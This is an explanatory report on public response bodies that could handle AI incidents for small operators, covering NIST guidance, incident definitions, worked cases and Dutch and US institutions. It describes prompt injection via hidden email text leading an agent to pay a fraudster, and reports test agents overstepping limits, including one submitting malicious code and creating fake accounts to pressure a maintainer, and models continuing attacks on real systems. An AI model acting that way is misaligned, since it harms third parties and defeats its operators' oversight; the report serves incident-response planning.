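# Public bodies that handle AI incidents for organisations without their own response teams

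## What these bodies do and who needs them

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system is attacked, or in which its use, misuse or malfunction causes harm. Some large companies employ people who can investigate such an event and find its cause. A small operator (an organisation that uses AI but has no specialist staff to handle incidents) has to buy help, do without, or turn to a response body, which is a public or sector-wide organisation that handles incidents for, or together with, the organisations it serves. Most working examples of such bodies come from computer security, where incidents usually involve an intruder. An AI system can also cause harm without an intruder, and it is unclear how many of the security methods still work in those cases.

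Suppose a clinic with two doctors and a receptionist pays a software company for an AI assistant that answers patients' questions on its website. One week the assistant starts telling people to stop their blood-pressure tablets before a routine blood test, and the clinic finds out when a patient faints and her husband calls. Someone may have broken into the vendor's system and changed the assistant's instructions, which would make this an intrusion. A member of staff may have uploaded an out-of-date leaflet. The model provider, the company that develops the underlying AI model, may have switched to a newer version that produces different answers from the same leaflet. Or nothing may have changed, and the model, whose answers vary between conversations, may have been answering this question incorrectly now and then for months. Either of the last two causes would make this a model-behaviour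 incident, one that originates in what the model itself said or did. All four causes look the same to the clinic's staff, and the assistant keeps answering patients while they don't know which one is responsible.

Computer security faced a similar shortage of help in November 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that spread to an estimated 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. Programmers at several universities soon worked out how to stop the worm, but many sites had disconnected from the network and could not receive the instructions. Within weeks, the US defence research agency DARPA was funding a permanent contact point at Carnegie Mellon University, the CERT Coordination Center. It became the model for computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs), which receive reports of security incidents and help resolve them.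 The teams formed an international association, FIRST, in 1990, and research networks in Europe and Australia soon had CSIRTs too. The US government opened US-CERT in 2003, and a 2016 EU directive required every member state to designate at least one CSIRT.

### The incident-handling cycle

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used description of what incident response teams do. The 2025 edition is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Special Publication 800-61, revision 3 (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The 2012 edition described a cycle of four phases, from preparation to a review after the incident. That suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and a team usually finished within a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months. The new edition therefore treats preparation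 as continuous work that supports detection, response and recovery, and recommends that staff share lessons as soon as they learn them.

Preparation mostly means deciding things early. Nelson and colleagues recommend a written policy on who may disconnect or shut down a system, a current list of the services that suppliers provide, and logs kept long enough to be there when needed. For the clinic, that would mean a page that names the assistant, its vendor and the model behind it, and gives the receptionist permission to switch the assistant off.

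Detecting incidents requires continuous monitoring, software that filters logged events down to a number people can read, and someone who can declare an incident when the events meet agreed criteria. The monitoring looks mainly for unauthorised activity, tampering and departures from expected behaviour, so it will rarely catch a wrong answer written in fluent English. The clinic would benefit more from a simpler recommendation in the same guide, that organisations give outsiders a way to report possible incidents and take those reports seriously.

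Response begins with triage, which means sorting reports by urgency and deciding what help each one gets; the guide rejects handling them first come, first served. Handlers then reconstruct the order of events, look for the root cause and preserve the evidence so that others can trust it. Meanwhile, they contain the incident, stopping it from causing more harm before anyone knows or has fixed its cause. Containment takes authority as well as skill, because shutting down an important service may need a decision from the organisation's leaders. It can also conflict with the investigation, because a team can learn more by leaving an attacker active and watching, but this risks further harm. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider authorising outside companies, such as their cloud provider, to contain certain incidents automatically on their behalf.

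To recover, staff restore systems from clean backups, install patches, change passwords and confirm that everything works normally. The clinic never had a copy of the model, so it cannot restore the model from a backup. If an update caused the problem, only the vendor or the model provider can restore the earlier version. Learning from the incident takes the least equipment (a meeting, a written account, an exercise that includes suppliers), but it needs somebody who understands what happened.

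An organisation can use incident handlers who are not its employees. Nelson and colleagues describe handlers who are on staff, on contract, or available when needed, for instance from a parent organisation or a business partner. A response body fits the third description.

The guide covers cybersecurity events only. Its definition of an incident requires either a threat to information or systems "without lawful authority" or a breach of law or security policy, and a provider that updates its own model ordinarily has that authority. The clinic could therefore suffer harm from an event that the standard cycle does not count as an incident. NIST held a workshop on 14 May 2026 to begin work on such gaps, and in the slides of *AI Incident Response* its staff proposed covering misuse and malfunction as well as attacks on AI. In a speaker's abstract in NIST (2026), Robert Saul, who runs customer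 incident response at Amazon Web Services, argued that organisations deploy AI faster than they update their response plans. He also argued that every phase needs rethinking when the target is a model or an AI agent, a system that takes actions through tools and connected services. Saul's company sells such services, but the clinic's missing backup is a small example of the problem he describes.

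### Sharing, reporting and responding

Discussions of AI incidents often conflate activities that need quite different institutions. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines these activities clearly. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, presented these slides at the same workshop.

Information sharing, in the Forum's sense, is a continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge in all directions among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, for collective learning and prevention. Incident reporting is formally notifying a designated authority, within a set time, that a qualifying incident has happened. Reports go one way, usually from industry to government, and give the authority a view of the whole field. Incident response is the work of containing, mitigating and recovering from a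 particular incident in real time, with the people it affects.

A body that only collects reports does not handle incidents, though its records may be useful for counting them and spotting patterns. If the clinic can only turn to a reporting portal, the receptionist fills in a form and receives a reference number while the assistant keeps telling patients to stop their tablets. In the NIST cycle, reporting is part of the communication during a response. The response also includes analysis, containment and recovery, each of which needs people who can act.

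In its workshop slides, the Frontier Model Forum warned against assuming that reporting mandates can substitute for response capability. The Forum has an interest in how governments set the rules, since its member companies would be among those filing mandatory reports, and the same slides advise against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. But the warning holds regardless of the Forum's motives, because a legal duty to report incidents does not provide people to investigate them. Reporting and response also conflict on timing, because a request for help is most useful before anyone understands the event, while a formal report can wait until its author does.

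### Who holds the logs, the skills and the switch

The clinic's difficulty comes partly from its size and partly from its place at the end of a supply chain. The model provider trains the model and usually sells access to it over the internet. A software vendor builds a product on the model by writing the standing instructions, connecting the documents the assistant draws its answers from, and choosing which version of the model to use. The clinic buys the product. Contracts differ, but a typical division looks like this.

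| Link in the chain | Records it is likely to hold | What its people know | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests and outputs from many customers, for as long as it keeps them; the history of model versions | How the company trained and tested the model | The model itself, its built-in safeguards, and which versions stay available |
| Software vendor | Transcripts, login records, past instructions and settings | How the product works, but less about why the model answers as it does | Instructions, connected documents, filters, the choice of model, and service to all its customers |
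| Small operator | Complaints, its own case files, perhaps recent transcripts | What the right answer was, and whom a wrong one could hurt | Its own uploads, and whether its staff and clients go on using the product |

To find out what caused the bad advice, an investigator would check the vendor's login records for an intrusion, the vendor's history of uploads and settings for a staff mistake, and the provider's version history for an update. To test for a persistent flaw, the investigator would ask the same version the same question many times. The clinic can do almost none of this alone, but it must take part because only its staff know which patients read the advice and what their doctors had told them.

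US hospitals often get AI tools from sources other than the supplier they know best, the company behind their electronic records. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals in 2025. They found that 32% had a chatbot for patients, and 83% of those got it solely from sources other than their records company. Among hospitals using generative AI, 85% had tools from third-party developers, while 29% had developed some themselves, most likely by adapting commercial models.

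Nelson and colleagues would use contracts to divide the work, specifying who passes which information to whom and who may act on the customer's behalf. They add that a provider that watches many customers may notice malicious activity sooner than any one of them. Small operators are poorly placed to make use of either the contract terms or the provider's wider view. The UK government's annual survey, DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), found that 12% of micro businesses, those with fewer than ten staff, had formally reviewed the security risks from their immediate suppliers. Sometimes the organisation has not chosen the supplier. RCGP's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* (2025) reports a poll of more than 2,100 British family doctors by the Royal College of General Practitioners and the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank. It found that 28% used AI in their work and that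 11% used tools they had obtained themselves, in which case the practice may have no contract with the supplier and no administrator account for the tool.

A response body can supply the skills this chain lacks. Vendors and model providers will still hold the logs and the power to alter the model, so the body will also need a way to get them to cooperate.

### How wide the gap is

The best evidence on small firms is a survey by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which covered 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities in the second half of 2025. Among large businesses, 76% had a formal incident response plan, compared with 57% of medium-sized businesses and 21% of micro businesses. When interviewers asked for the person most responsible for cyber security, they reached someone in an IT role at only 3% of micro businesses. More often, they reached the owner or chief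 executive. One charity without a plan said it would "probably play it by ear", and interviews suggested that many organisations with plans had never tested them.

Many businesses are taking up AI before they have prepared for it to fail. In the same survey, 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Only 24% of these had security practices for its risks, and another 38% planned to introduce some within a year.

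Hospitals show a similar split between those backed by a larger organisation and those without one. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) covers US hospitals that used predictive AI, meaning models that produce risk scores or classifications. In 2024, 62% of hospitals in a multi-hospital system evaluated or monitored all or most of their models after introducing them, compared with 38% of independent hospitals. The share was 47% for critical access hospitals, which are small and remote. Newer generative tools may have made this worse. Richwine and colleagues found that, after adjusting for other differences, critical access hospitals were less likely than others to adopt predictive AI but no less likely to adopt generative AI.

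There is less evidence on councils. The Local Government Association (LGA) surveyed English councils between December 2024 and February 2025 for its *State of the sector* (2025). The share using no AI had fallen from 19% to 11% in a year, according to The MJ's *AI use increases but barriers remain*, and the LGA called for a concerted effort to give the workforce the skills it lacked. A University of Birmingham study, *AI in local government* (2026), found that councils had few specialist staff and that these were unevenly spread. Neither finding measures the ability to handle an incident, but both make it unlikely that most councils could trace a fault inside a model.

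Even organisations with specialists are often unsure how well they could handle an AI incident. ISACA (2026), a professional association for auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 of them worldwide. Of these, 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, and only 12% reported a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI. Another question found that 43% were highly confident their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators. ISACA sells AI training, so its findings call for some caution. But its respondents do jobs that small operators have no staff for, so a clinic or a parish charity would probably do worse.

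Other evidence suggests that the need is more limited. Nearly half of British micro businesses (44%) already have an outside security provider, so many small operators have somebody to call, at least about an intrusion. In the DSIT survey, 45% of businesses considered AI irrelevant to them. Most security breaches were also minor. The median business put the cost of its worst one at nothing, although one in twenty put it at £4,000 or more. Among businesses that did not report their worst breach outside the organisation, 72% thought it too insignificant, and only 10% did not know whom to tell. These figures concern security breaches, and a cost in pounds would miss most of the harm in the clinic's case. Still, they suggest that a response body would waste effort by trying to investigate everything that goes wrong, and that its value lies in handling a much smaller number of serious incidents.

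## Deciding which AI incidents to accept

A response body that intends to help with only a few serious incidents needs a rule for choosing them that whoever answers the phone can apply within minutes. Several public definitions of an AI incident exist. The American ones mostly sort events by cause, such as whether somebody attacked the AI system, misused it, or used it normally and got a harmful result. Small operators usually call before anybody knows the cause, so a body that used one of these definitions to decide which incidents to accept would need information that callers don't have.

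### Attacks on AI and harm caused by AI

NIST staff sketched two categories of incident at the May 2026 workshop: "AI under attack", where the AI system is the target, and "AI-induced incidents", where it is the source of the harm (Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*).

They borrowed a working definition of attacks on AI from a playbook by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It covers events that, without legal authority, compromise or are about to compromise an AI system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. It also covers such events when they affect other systems that the AI enables or creates, or information held on any of these systems. Their examples include prompt injection (getting an AI to follow instructions planted in text it reads), data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), model theft, and break-ins at the cloud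 companies and suppliers that an AI system depends on.

An AI-induced incident is one where the development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm without anyone compromising its security. There are two kinds, misuse and malfunction. Misuse is when people use a working model to do harm, such as a criminal who gets help with a biological weapon or a state that runs a hacking campaign through several customer accounts. Malfunction, which includes model-behaviour incidents, covers hallucinations, which are fluent false statements; sycophancy, where a model encourages a user's delusions or self-harm; reward hacking, where a model takes a shortcut that satisfies its goal as written but not as intended; and failures in places such as power plants.

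Together, the categories cover every possible cause of the clinic's bad advice about blood-pressure tablets. But Raunak and Cihon added that NIST might limit which harms count, for instance to those affecting national security and public safety, and they gave the planned guidance on misuse and malfunction the same emphasis. Under that limit, one patient fainting in her kitchen would count only if "public safety" were read broadly. A body for small operators can adopt the categories without the limit, because most of the incidents reported to it will involve harm to one patient or client.

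Attackers can also use AI as a tool. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, distinguished between AI as a target, AI as a deceiver, which writes more convincing phishing emails, and AI as a "force-multiplier", which can run an attack campaign by itself. The definition of AI under attack covers AI as a target but not AI as a deceiver. Suppose a school bursar pays a false invoice because a cloned voice on the phone sounded like the head teacher. Misuse of AI caused the loss, so Raunak and Cihon's AI-induced category would include it. Yet the school has no AI system to examine, and the police or a CSIRT can treat the call like any other fraud. The response body would do better to record the case and pass it on, keeping its own staff for incidents that require studying an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions.

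### Control incidents

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced AI agents. US agencies now call AI "super intelligence", or SI, because of an executive order that, according to ExecutiveGov, applies to their official communications and non-statutory documents. *Key Practices* therefore uses the term "SI control incident" for a case in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or keep humans in oversight. The operator is whoever runs the agent, whether a large laboratory or a small firm.

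A control incident is a much narrower idea than an AI-induced incident in that it applies only to agents, so a chatbot that only produces text cannot have one. It is wider in that nobody has to suffer harm. An agent that switches off its own monitoring inside a sealed laboratory has caused a control incident even if it affects no outsider. The document also defines a near-miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

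The word "implicitly" matters because operators rarely write down everything they take for granted. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, set agents a hacking exercise with internet access and some of their safety filters off. The agents took 19 unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which an agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it, which the maintainer refused to do. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that the agents had no specific instruction against using the open internet or manipulating people. If only written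 limits counted, it would be hard to say which one the agent broke. If implicit limits count too, the event qualifies, but somebody has to judge afterwards what the operator had assumed, and a small firm that gives an agent its inbox and a one-line task will have assumed a lot.

"Uninstructed" also has a technical meaning, which is that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the action. If an agent obeys a planted instruction, or if someone built a hidden trigger into the model, the resulting action counts as instructed, and the agencies do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. Frances Green, a lawyer writing in the National Law Review, interprets the question as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

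This distinction matters because a provider whose agent obeyed an attacker has to make the model better at ignoring planted text, while a provider whose agent broke its limits unprompted has to find out why the model put finishing the task ahead of those limits. But only an investigation can show which happened. A business owner who finds that an agent has emailed her client list to a stranger cannot tell whether the agent had read a planted instruction an hour earlier. An incident can also have both causes. For example, a planted message might ask for one invoice, and the agent might then send the whole folder in an attempt to be more helpful.

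NIST, NSA and CISA also distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. One can cause the other, as when an agent breaks into a third party's computers. Many control incidents involve no break-in, and the agencies mention agents that make unauthorised payments, contact outsiders without permission or move machinery.

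### The organisations an agent reaches

The practices are meant primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. The intended readers do not include an organisation that only owns a website that someone else's agent has entered.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* makes this its main complaint. Its author, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. In about half of them, the agent reached an outside party, such as a security vendor or an Australian government health portal. None of these outside parties was training or testing an agent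 at the time. The author also objects that the definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection, a danger for any business that lets an agent read its email.

The complaint is fair about the guidance as a whole but somewhat unfair about its reporting advice, which does include victims as people to notify. The agencies recommend that developers set up a channel through which affected outsiders can report incidents. According to the National Law Review's summary, they also advise developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those who were not its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with those organisations' responders. After meeting their legal reporting duties, developers are advised to voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses, concentrating on what the agent did without permission and why. But the guidance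 does not advise victims on what to do before a notice comes, or on what to do with a timeline and transcript if they have no responders to read them. The gap on prompt injection is smaller than it looks, because prompt injection is the first example in NIST's other category, AI under attack.

NIST plans to do more but has given no dates. According to ExecutiveGov, future phases may address the training and evaluation of agentic AI, which would still leave out an organisation that does neither. The plans that followed the workshop are more promising for small operators. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST will update its incident response guide and is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026),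 also lists clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as future work. A body that opens before this guidance is published will need its own intake rule, and it can expect the guidance on intrusions before the guidance on malfunctions.

### Definitions built on harm

International definitions are based on consequences, which makes them easier for a caller to apply. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, distinguishes an AI incident, which has led to harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm. Eurasia Review describes this distinction as a useful basis for comparing cases across borders. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets a higher threshold for what it calls a "serious incident".

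| Definition | What must have happened | Events that count | Events that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD: AI incident | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system led, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | A patient faints after following a chatbot's advice; an agent pays a client's money to a fraudster | A nurse spots the bad advice before any patient acts on it |
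| OECD: AI hazard | The same, except that the harm is plausible and has not occurred | The bad advice that the nurse spotted | A chatbot misquotes the price of a parking permit by a few pence |
| EU AI Act: serious incident | An incident or malfunction of an AI system led, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | A patient has a stroke after a chatbot tells her to stop her tablets; a recruitment tool unlawfully rejects women | A patient faints and recovers within minutes; any near-miss |

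These definitions all cover incidents with or without an attacker, but they differ in how much harm must result. The EU's threshold is suited to deciding when a provider must file a formal report, but it would be a poor test for deciding when to give help. Under it, the clinic couldn't ask anyone to look at the assistant until a patient had come to serious harm.

The OECD's definition of a hazard is also slightly wider than the American agencies' definition of a near-miss, because it covers standing circumstances as well as events. One such circumstance is a flaw that a pharmacist notices while trying out a chatbot after hours. A response body has reason to want both kinds of report, because the pharmacist's discovery may be the only warning before a customer encounters the flaw.

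### How often there is an attacker

A public body that accepted only incidents involving an attacker would have excluded nearly every AI failure in the older public record. In 2021 In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, analysed 169 AI incidents with the law firm BNH.AI. Brennen (2026) reports in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* that 95% were unintentional, which leaves eight or nine that involved an attacker. The unintentional causes included discrimination, decisions the system had no authority to make, user errors, and data drift, where conditions change so that they no longer match what the model was trained on.

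That figure is old, and it probably overstated the share of incidents without an attacker even at the time. In-Q-Tel took all its cases from public media reports of events between 1988 and 2021. A journalist can find people whom a biased hiring tool rejected, but a company whose model is stolen may keep quiet or never notice. The period also ended before millions of people used chatbots, and before small firms could buy an agent that reads their email and so can follow a stranger's instructions. The OECD's incident monitor has a similar weakness because it gathers cases from international news. According to Eurasia Review, the OECD acknowledges that these are only some of the incidents that occur.

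More recent counts are narrower. The roughly 30 disclosures by the four large developers concern agents that exceeded their limits in training or testing, and the TechRadar article estimates that the true number is over 80. This selection mostly leaves out incidents with an attacker, so the counts cannot show what share of all AI incidents involve one. Rates from testing are also a poor guide to ordinary use, and they vary enormously. The AI Security Institute's figure works out at 8% of runs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and by late July 2026 had found three incidents of unauthorised access to real organisations, or about one in 47,000 runs, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). The Institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, while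 Anthropic had meant its tests to be sealed.

A new response body therefore cannot predict from published figures how many of its callers will have an intruder. It can reasonably expect that many will not, and it can improve on the published figures by recording the cause of each case it closes, or that nobody found one.

### Three cases

An accountant who works alone has an AI agent that reads her inbox and pays her clients' suppliers. One morning she finds that £9,400 has gone to an account she does not recognise. A fraudster had sent an email saying that a supplier had changed banks, in a line of white text on a white background that the agent could read but she could not see. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, points out that this kind of attack requires only a malicious instruction in an email, not access to the victim's systems, and that the damage is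 under way by the time anyone detects it (FDD, 2026).

In NIST's terms, this is AI under attack. It is not a control incident, because an adversary instructed the agent. It is an OECD incident because the client lost money, and it is also an EU serious incident if £9,400 counts as serious harm to property. The accountant can't work out any of this from her bank statement. The agent could have made the same payment because it misread a genuine invoice, which would be a malfunction, or because it ignored a rule that she must approve each payment, which could be a control incident. A thief with her banking password could have made the payment without the agent. To tell these cases apart, an investigator has to compare what the agent read with a log of what it did.

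A pharmacy's chatbot tells a father to give his three-year-old daughter three times the dose of liquid paracetamol printed on the label. The model has hallucinated the figure, and nobody has tampered with the system. Raunak and Cihon's list puts hallucinations under malfunction, so this is an AI-induced incident if it causes harm. It cannot be a control incident, even if the vendor had instructed the chatbot never to discuss doses, because the chatbot takes no actions.

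The OECD label is "incident" if the father trusts the chatbot and his daughter falls ill, and "hazard" if he checks the bottle. The EU label depends on how ill she becomes. If someone had altered the leaflet from which the chatbot took its answer, the case moves to "AI under attack". The next parent to ask about the same medicine runs the same risk whichever label applies.

**A test agent breaks into an unrelated club's website.** The treasurer of a cycling club that uses no AI finds that someone logged in to its booking site as administrator at three in the morning and copied the membership list. The intruder was an agent being tested by an AI developer that believed its test network was isolated.

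Anthropic's three incidents happened in much this way. Help Net Security explains that the company had set its models a hacking exercise and told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. It is hard to settle whether such an event is a control incident. The operator had instructed the agent to break into systems, and the agent's only error was to choose real ones. But NIST, NSA and CISA give an agent exploiting a misconfiguration introduced by human error as a possible example of a control incident. The models also reasoned differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and carried on, which fits the definition well. Mythos 5 noted that it was on the live internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic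 would have liked. Only the developer has the records that show which of these happened.

For the cycling club, the event is an intrusion regardless of the agent's reasoning. The agent entered the club's system without lawful authority, which meets the ordinary definition of a cybersecurity incident, and the TechRadar article rightly advises victims to report it as one. The treasurer has no reason to mention AI when he calls, and he may not learn for a long time that it was involved. According to the article, Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies.

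### An intake rule

These cases suggest a rule that relies only on what a caller can observe. The body should accept a report if it concerns an organisation in its constituency (the defined set of organisations it serves), if an AI system may have played a part, and if the event has harmed someone, is still going on, or could foreseeably have caused harm. The AI system need not belong to the caller. The person who takes the call asks what the system did, whether it is still running, who supplied it and who was affected, and records the cause as "unknown".

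Specialists can fill in the cause later, using NIST's categories and marking control incidents separately. They can update the entry as often as the evidence requires without closing the case or making the caller start again elsewhere. Brennen warns that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed, so a body that required a cause before accepting a report could respond weeks late. Eurasia Review recommends that incident records keep observed behaviour separate from hypotheses about what an agent intended. A similar separation is useful on the first call, for example to record "the assistant told three patients to stop their tablets" as a fact and "we've been hacked" as a guess.

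The cause of an incident still matters a good deal in deciding who works on it. While the cause is unknown, the body should check for an intruder as well as for a fault in the model. Mistaking an intrusion for a model error lets the attacker keep his access, which is worse than wasting a few hours of a security specialist's time on a model error.

Accepting such a wide range of incidents will bring in more cases than the body can investigate, so acceptance should entitle a caller only to a record and some advice. Severity is a better basis than cause for deciding which cases to investigate. The body could always investigate when the harm reaches the EU's level of a serious incident, and below that level when the same system could hurt other people. The pharmacy's chatbot would therefore deserve attention even if the father checked the bottle, because other parents will ask it the same question.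 If a parking-permit chatbot is wrong by a few pence, the body can refer the caller to the vendor's help desk.

Some incidents will still need to go to other organisations. A bursar deceived by a cloned voice needs the police and her bank. A cycling club treasurer who can report only a break-in to the club's booking site needs a computer security incident response team (CSIRT), but the response body should ask the CSIRT for a copy of such reports. If an AI developer discloses months later that one of its agents accessed the site, the response body can then match the disclosure to the treasurer's report and tell the club which agent was involved.

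## Choosing where the body sits

An intake rule is useful only if somebody answers calls for help. A government could give that job to its national cybersecurity centre, a team that serves one sector, a membership body, a university, an AI safety institute or a regulator. For small operators, the choice mainly affects whether they are allowed to call, whether anyone answers at night, whether the person who answers understands AI models, and whether asking for help could get them fined.

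### National and sectoral teams in the Netherlands

The Netherlands has a national CSIRT, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and several sectoral ones, and it redrew the boundaries between them in 2026. The NCSC's reporting line is open day and night, according to its *24/7 support* page, but it acts as the response team only for critical and essential organisations in certain sectors. The Cyberbeveiligingswet, which puts the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive into Dutch law, took effect on 15 August 2026 and gives the organisations it covers a right to support from a CSIRT. ICT&health's *Cyberbeveiligingswet* (2026) puts their number at 8,000 to 10,000. The NCSC estimates that about 2.4 million Dutch businesses and organisations rely on digital systems, according to IO+'s *The Netherlands has four times as many cybersecurity companies* (2026), so the act covers fewer than one in 200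 of them.

A national team still has an advantage in handling AI incidents because it can take reports from different sectors. A clinic's assistant, a school's homework helper and a council's parking chatbot may all use the same commercial model, and a team that receives reports about all three could notice that they are failing in the same way.

The American counterpart, CISA, already has a channel for AI security incidents. In January 2025 it released the playbook from which NIST later took its definition of attacks on AI (CISA, 2025). The playbook explains how partners in CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a programme of agencies and companies, can voluntarily share information about these incidents, and what CISA will do with it. The clinic with the faulty assistant is not a partner, and its problem may not involve security.

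Sectoral teams know their callers better. Petra Oldengarm, an independent adviser who studied the Dutch system for the government, counted six CSIRTs, including the NCSC and teams for water authorities, for universities and research institutes, for health care and for municipalities.

Z-CERT, the health-care team, is a non-profit foundation dating from November 2016, and members of its constituency sit on its supervisory board, according to TF-CSIRT's *Z-CERT (NL)*, an entry in a European directory of response teams. The health ministry and the national associations of hospitals, university hospitals and mental health providers asked for it. In its charter, Z-CERT (2023) counted about 320 member organisations, all of which had joined voluntarily. It checked their internet addresses daily against lists of viruses and hijacked machines. It also warned them about flaws in medical devices, advised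 them during incidents and did limited forensic work. It did not monitor their internal networks and had no authority to make decisions for them.

Two clauses in that charter would cause trouble for a small operator. Z-CERT refers end users to their own system administrator instead of supporting them directly, and it will not train administrators "on the fly". That is reasonable for a hospital with an IT department, but the clinic has no administrator for Z-CERT to talk to.

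Since 1 April 2026, Z-CERT has offered Dutch care institutions specialist help around the clock through four private companies (ICT&health, *Z-CERT breidt cybercrisisnetwerk voor zorgsector uit*, 2026). Atos and Fox-IT have four-year appointments as its national partners, while KPN Health and Tesorion supply further capacity. Their staff analyse incidents, contain them and help with recovery. On 5 October 2026, Z-CERT formally became the statutory CSIRT for health care and for manufacturers of medical devices (ICT&health, *Z-CERT krijgt wettelijke rol bij cyberincidenten in de zorg*, 2026). About 750 care organisations had registered under the act and so had a right to its support (Wilman, *Geregistreerde zorgorganisaties krijgen wettelijk recht op ondersteuning bij cyberaanvallen*, 2026).

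The clinic would probably not be one of the 750. The act generally applies to care providers with at least 50 full-time staff, or with both turnover and a balance sheet above €10 million, and most small practices fall below that. In Skipr's *NVZ verdiept samenwerking met Z-CERT om cyberveiligheid te verbeteren*, Z-CERT's director, Wim Hafkamp, says the team wants to work with all care organisations, even those outside its statutory task, though he was speaking about the Z-CERT Academy, which provides advice and threat information. Z-CERT also promises in *Our role in Dutch Healthcare* to extend its services to more providers. For now, the providers with the fewest staff have the weakest claim on its help. Z-CERT's charter covers computer security incidents, so even a large hospital would have a clear claim to help with a faulty chatbot only if an attack were possible.

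The municipal team, the Informatiebeveiligingsdienst (IBD, the Information Security Service), is instead part of VNG, the association of Dutch municipalities. A 2022 document from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, describes how the IBD supported councils' crisis teams and held "Code Red" sessions, where trusted contacts from the municipalities discussed recent incidents. It also ran lunchtime meetings for town clerks after a ransomware attack on the municipality of Hof van Twente. Officials talk frankly about their own failures only to people they trust, so these meetings are a fair sign that the IBD had earned some trust. In November 2025 a group of municipalities proposed a motion to guarantee the service's funding, staff and continuity. The board of VNG (2025) shared their concerns and recommended adopting the motion.

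At about that time, a draft government rule on Internetconsultatie.nl, the Dutch public consultation site, named the IBD as the CSIRT for municipalities. But when the act took effect, the NCSC filled the role temporarily while officials decided on the team and its safeguards, according to Digital Government, a Dutch government website. On 13 October 2026 the government gave the NCSC the role permanently. According to Digital Government's *FAQs about CSIRT services for municipalities and intergovernmental arrangements*, 342 municipalities and about 200 joint bodies now report significant incidents to the NCSC. The IBD becomes a "liaison organisation" and has no access to those reports.

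Digital Government attributes the decision to "a careful assessment". Opening hours may have been a factor, since the TF-CSIRT directory lists the IBD as open from nine to five on weekdays, while the NCSC's line is open around the clock. Councils gained cover at night, but the advisers who know most about how a town hall works no longer see the incidents. The NCSC and the IBD are still working out what information the IBD will receive. A country that adds an AI body beside its CSIRTs could easily repeat this problem by sending reports to one organisation when the people who understand them work at another.

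### Membership centres and the American AI-ISAC

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) is a membership body through which a sector shares threat information. US examples include WaterISAC, for water and wastewater utilities, and the Multi-State ISAC, for state and local governments. Analysts at an ISAC collect warnings from members, governments and one another, and pass on what is relevant to the sector. Members may speak more openly there than to a government, and a small utility gets analysis it could not produce itself. But a member that receives good warnings may still have no one to investigate its own chatbot, and an organisation that has not joined may get neither warnings nor an investigation.

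In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which proposed an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI security threats across critical infrastructure. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC not tied to a particular sector. The Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. The plan lists federal capacity for AI incident response as a separate aim, so it does not treat the ISAC as a response team.

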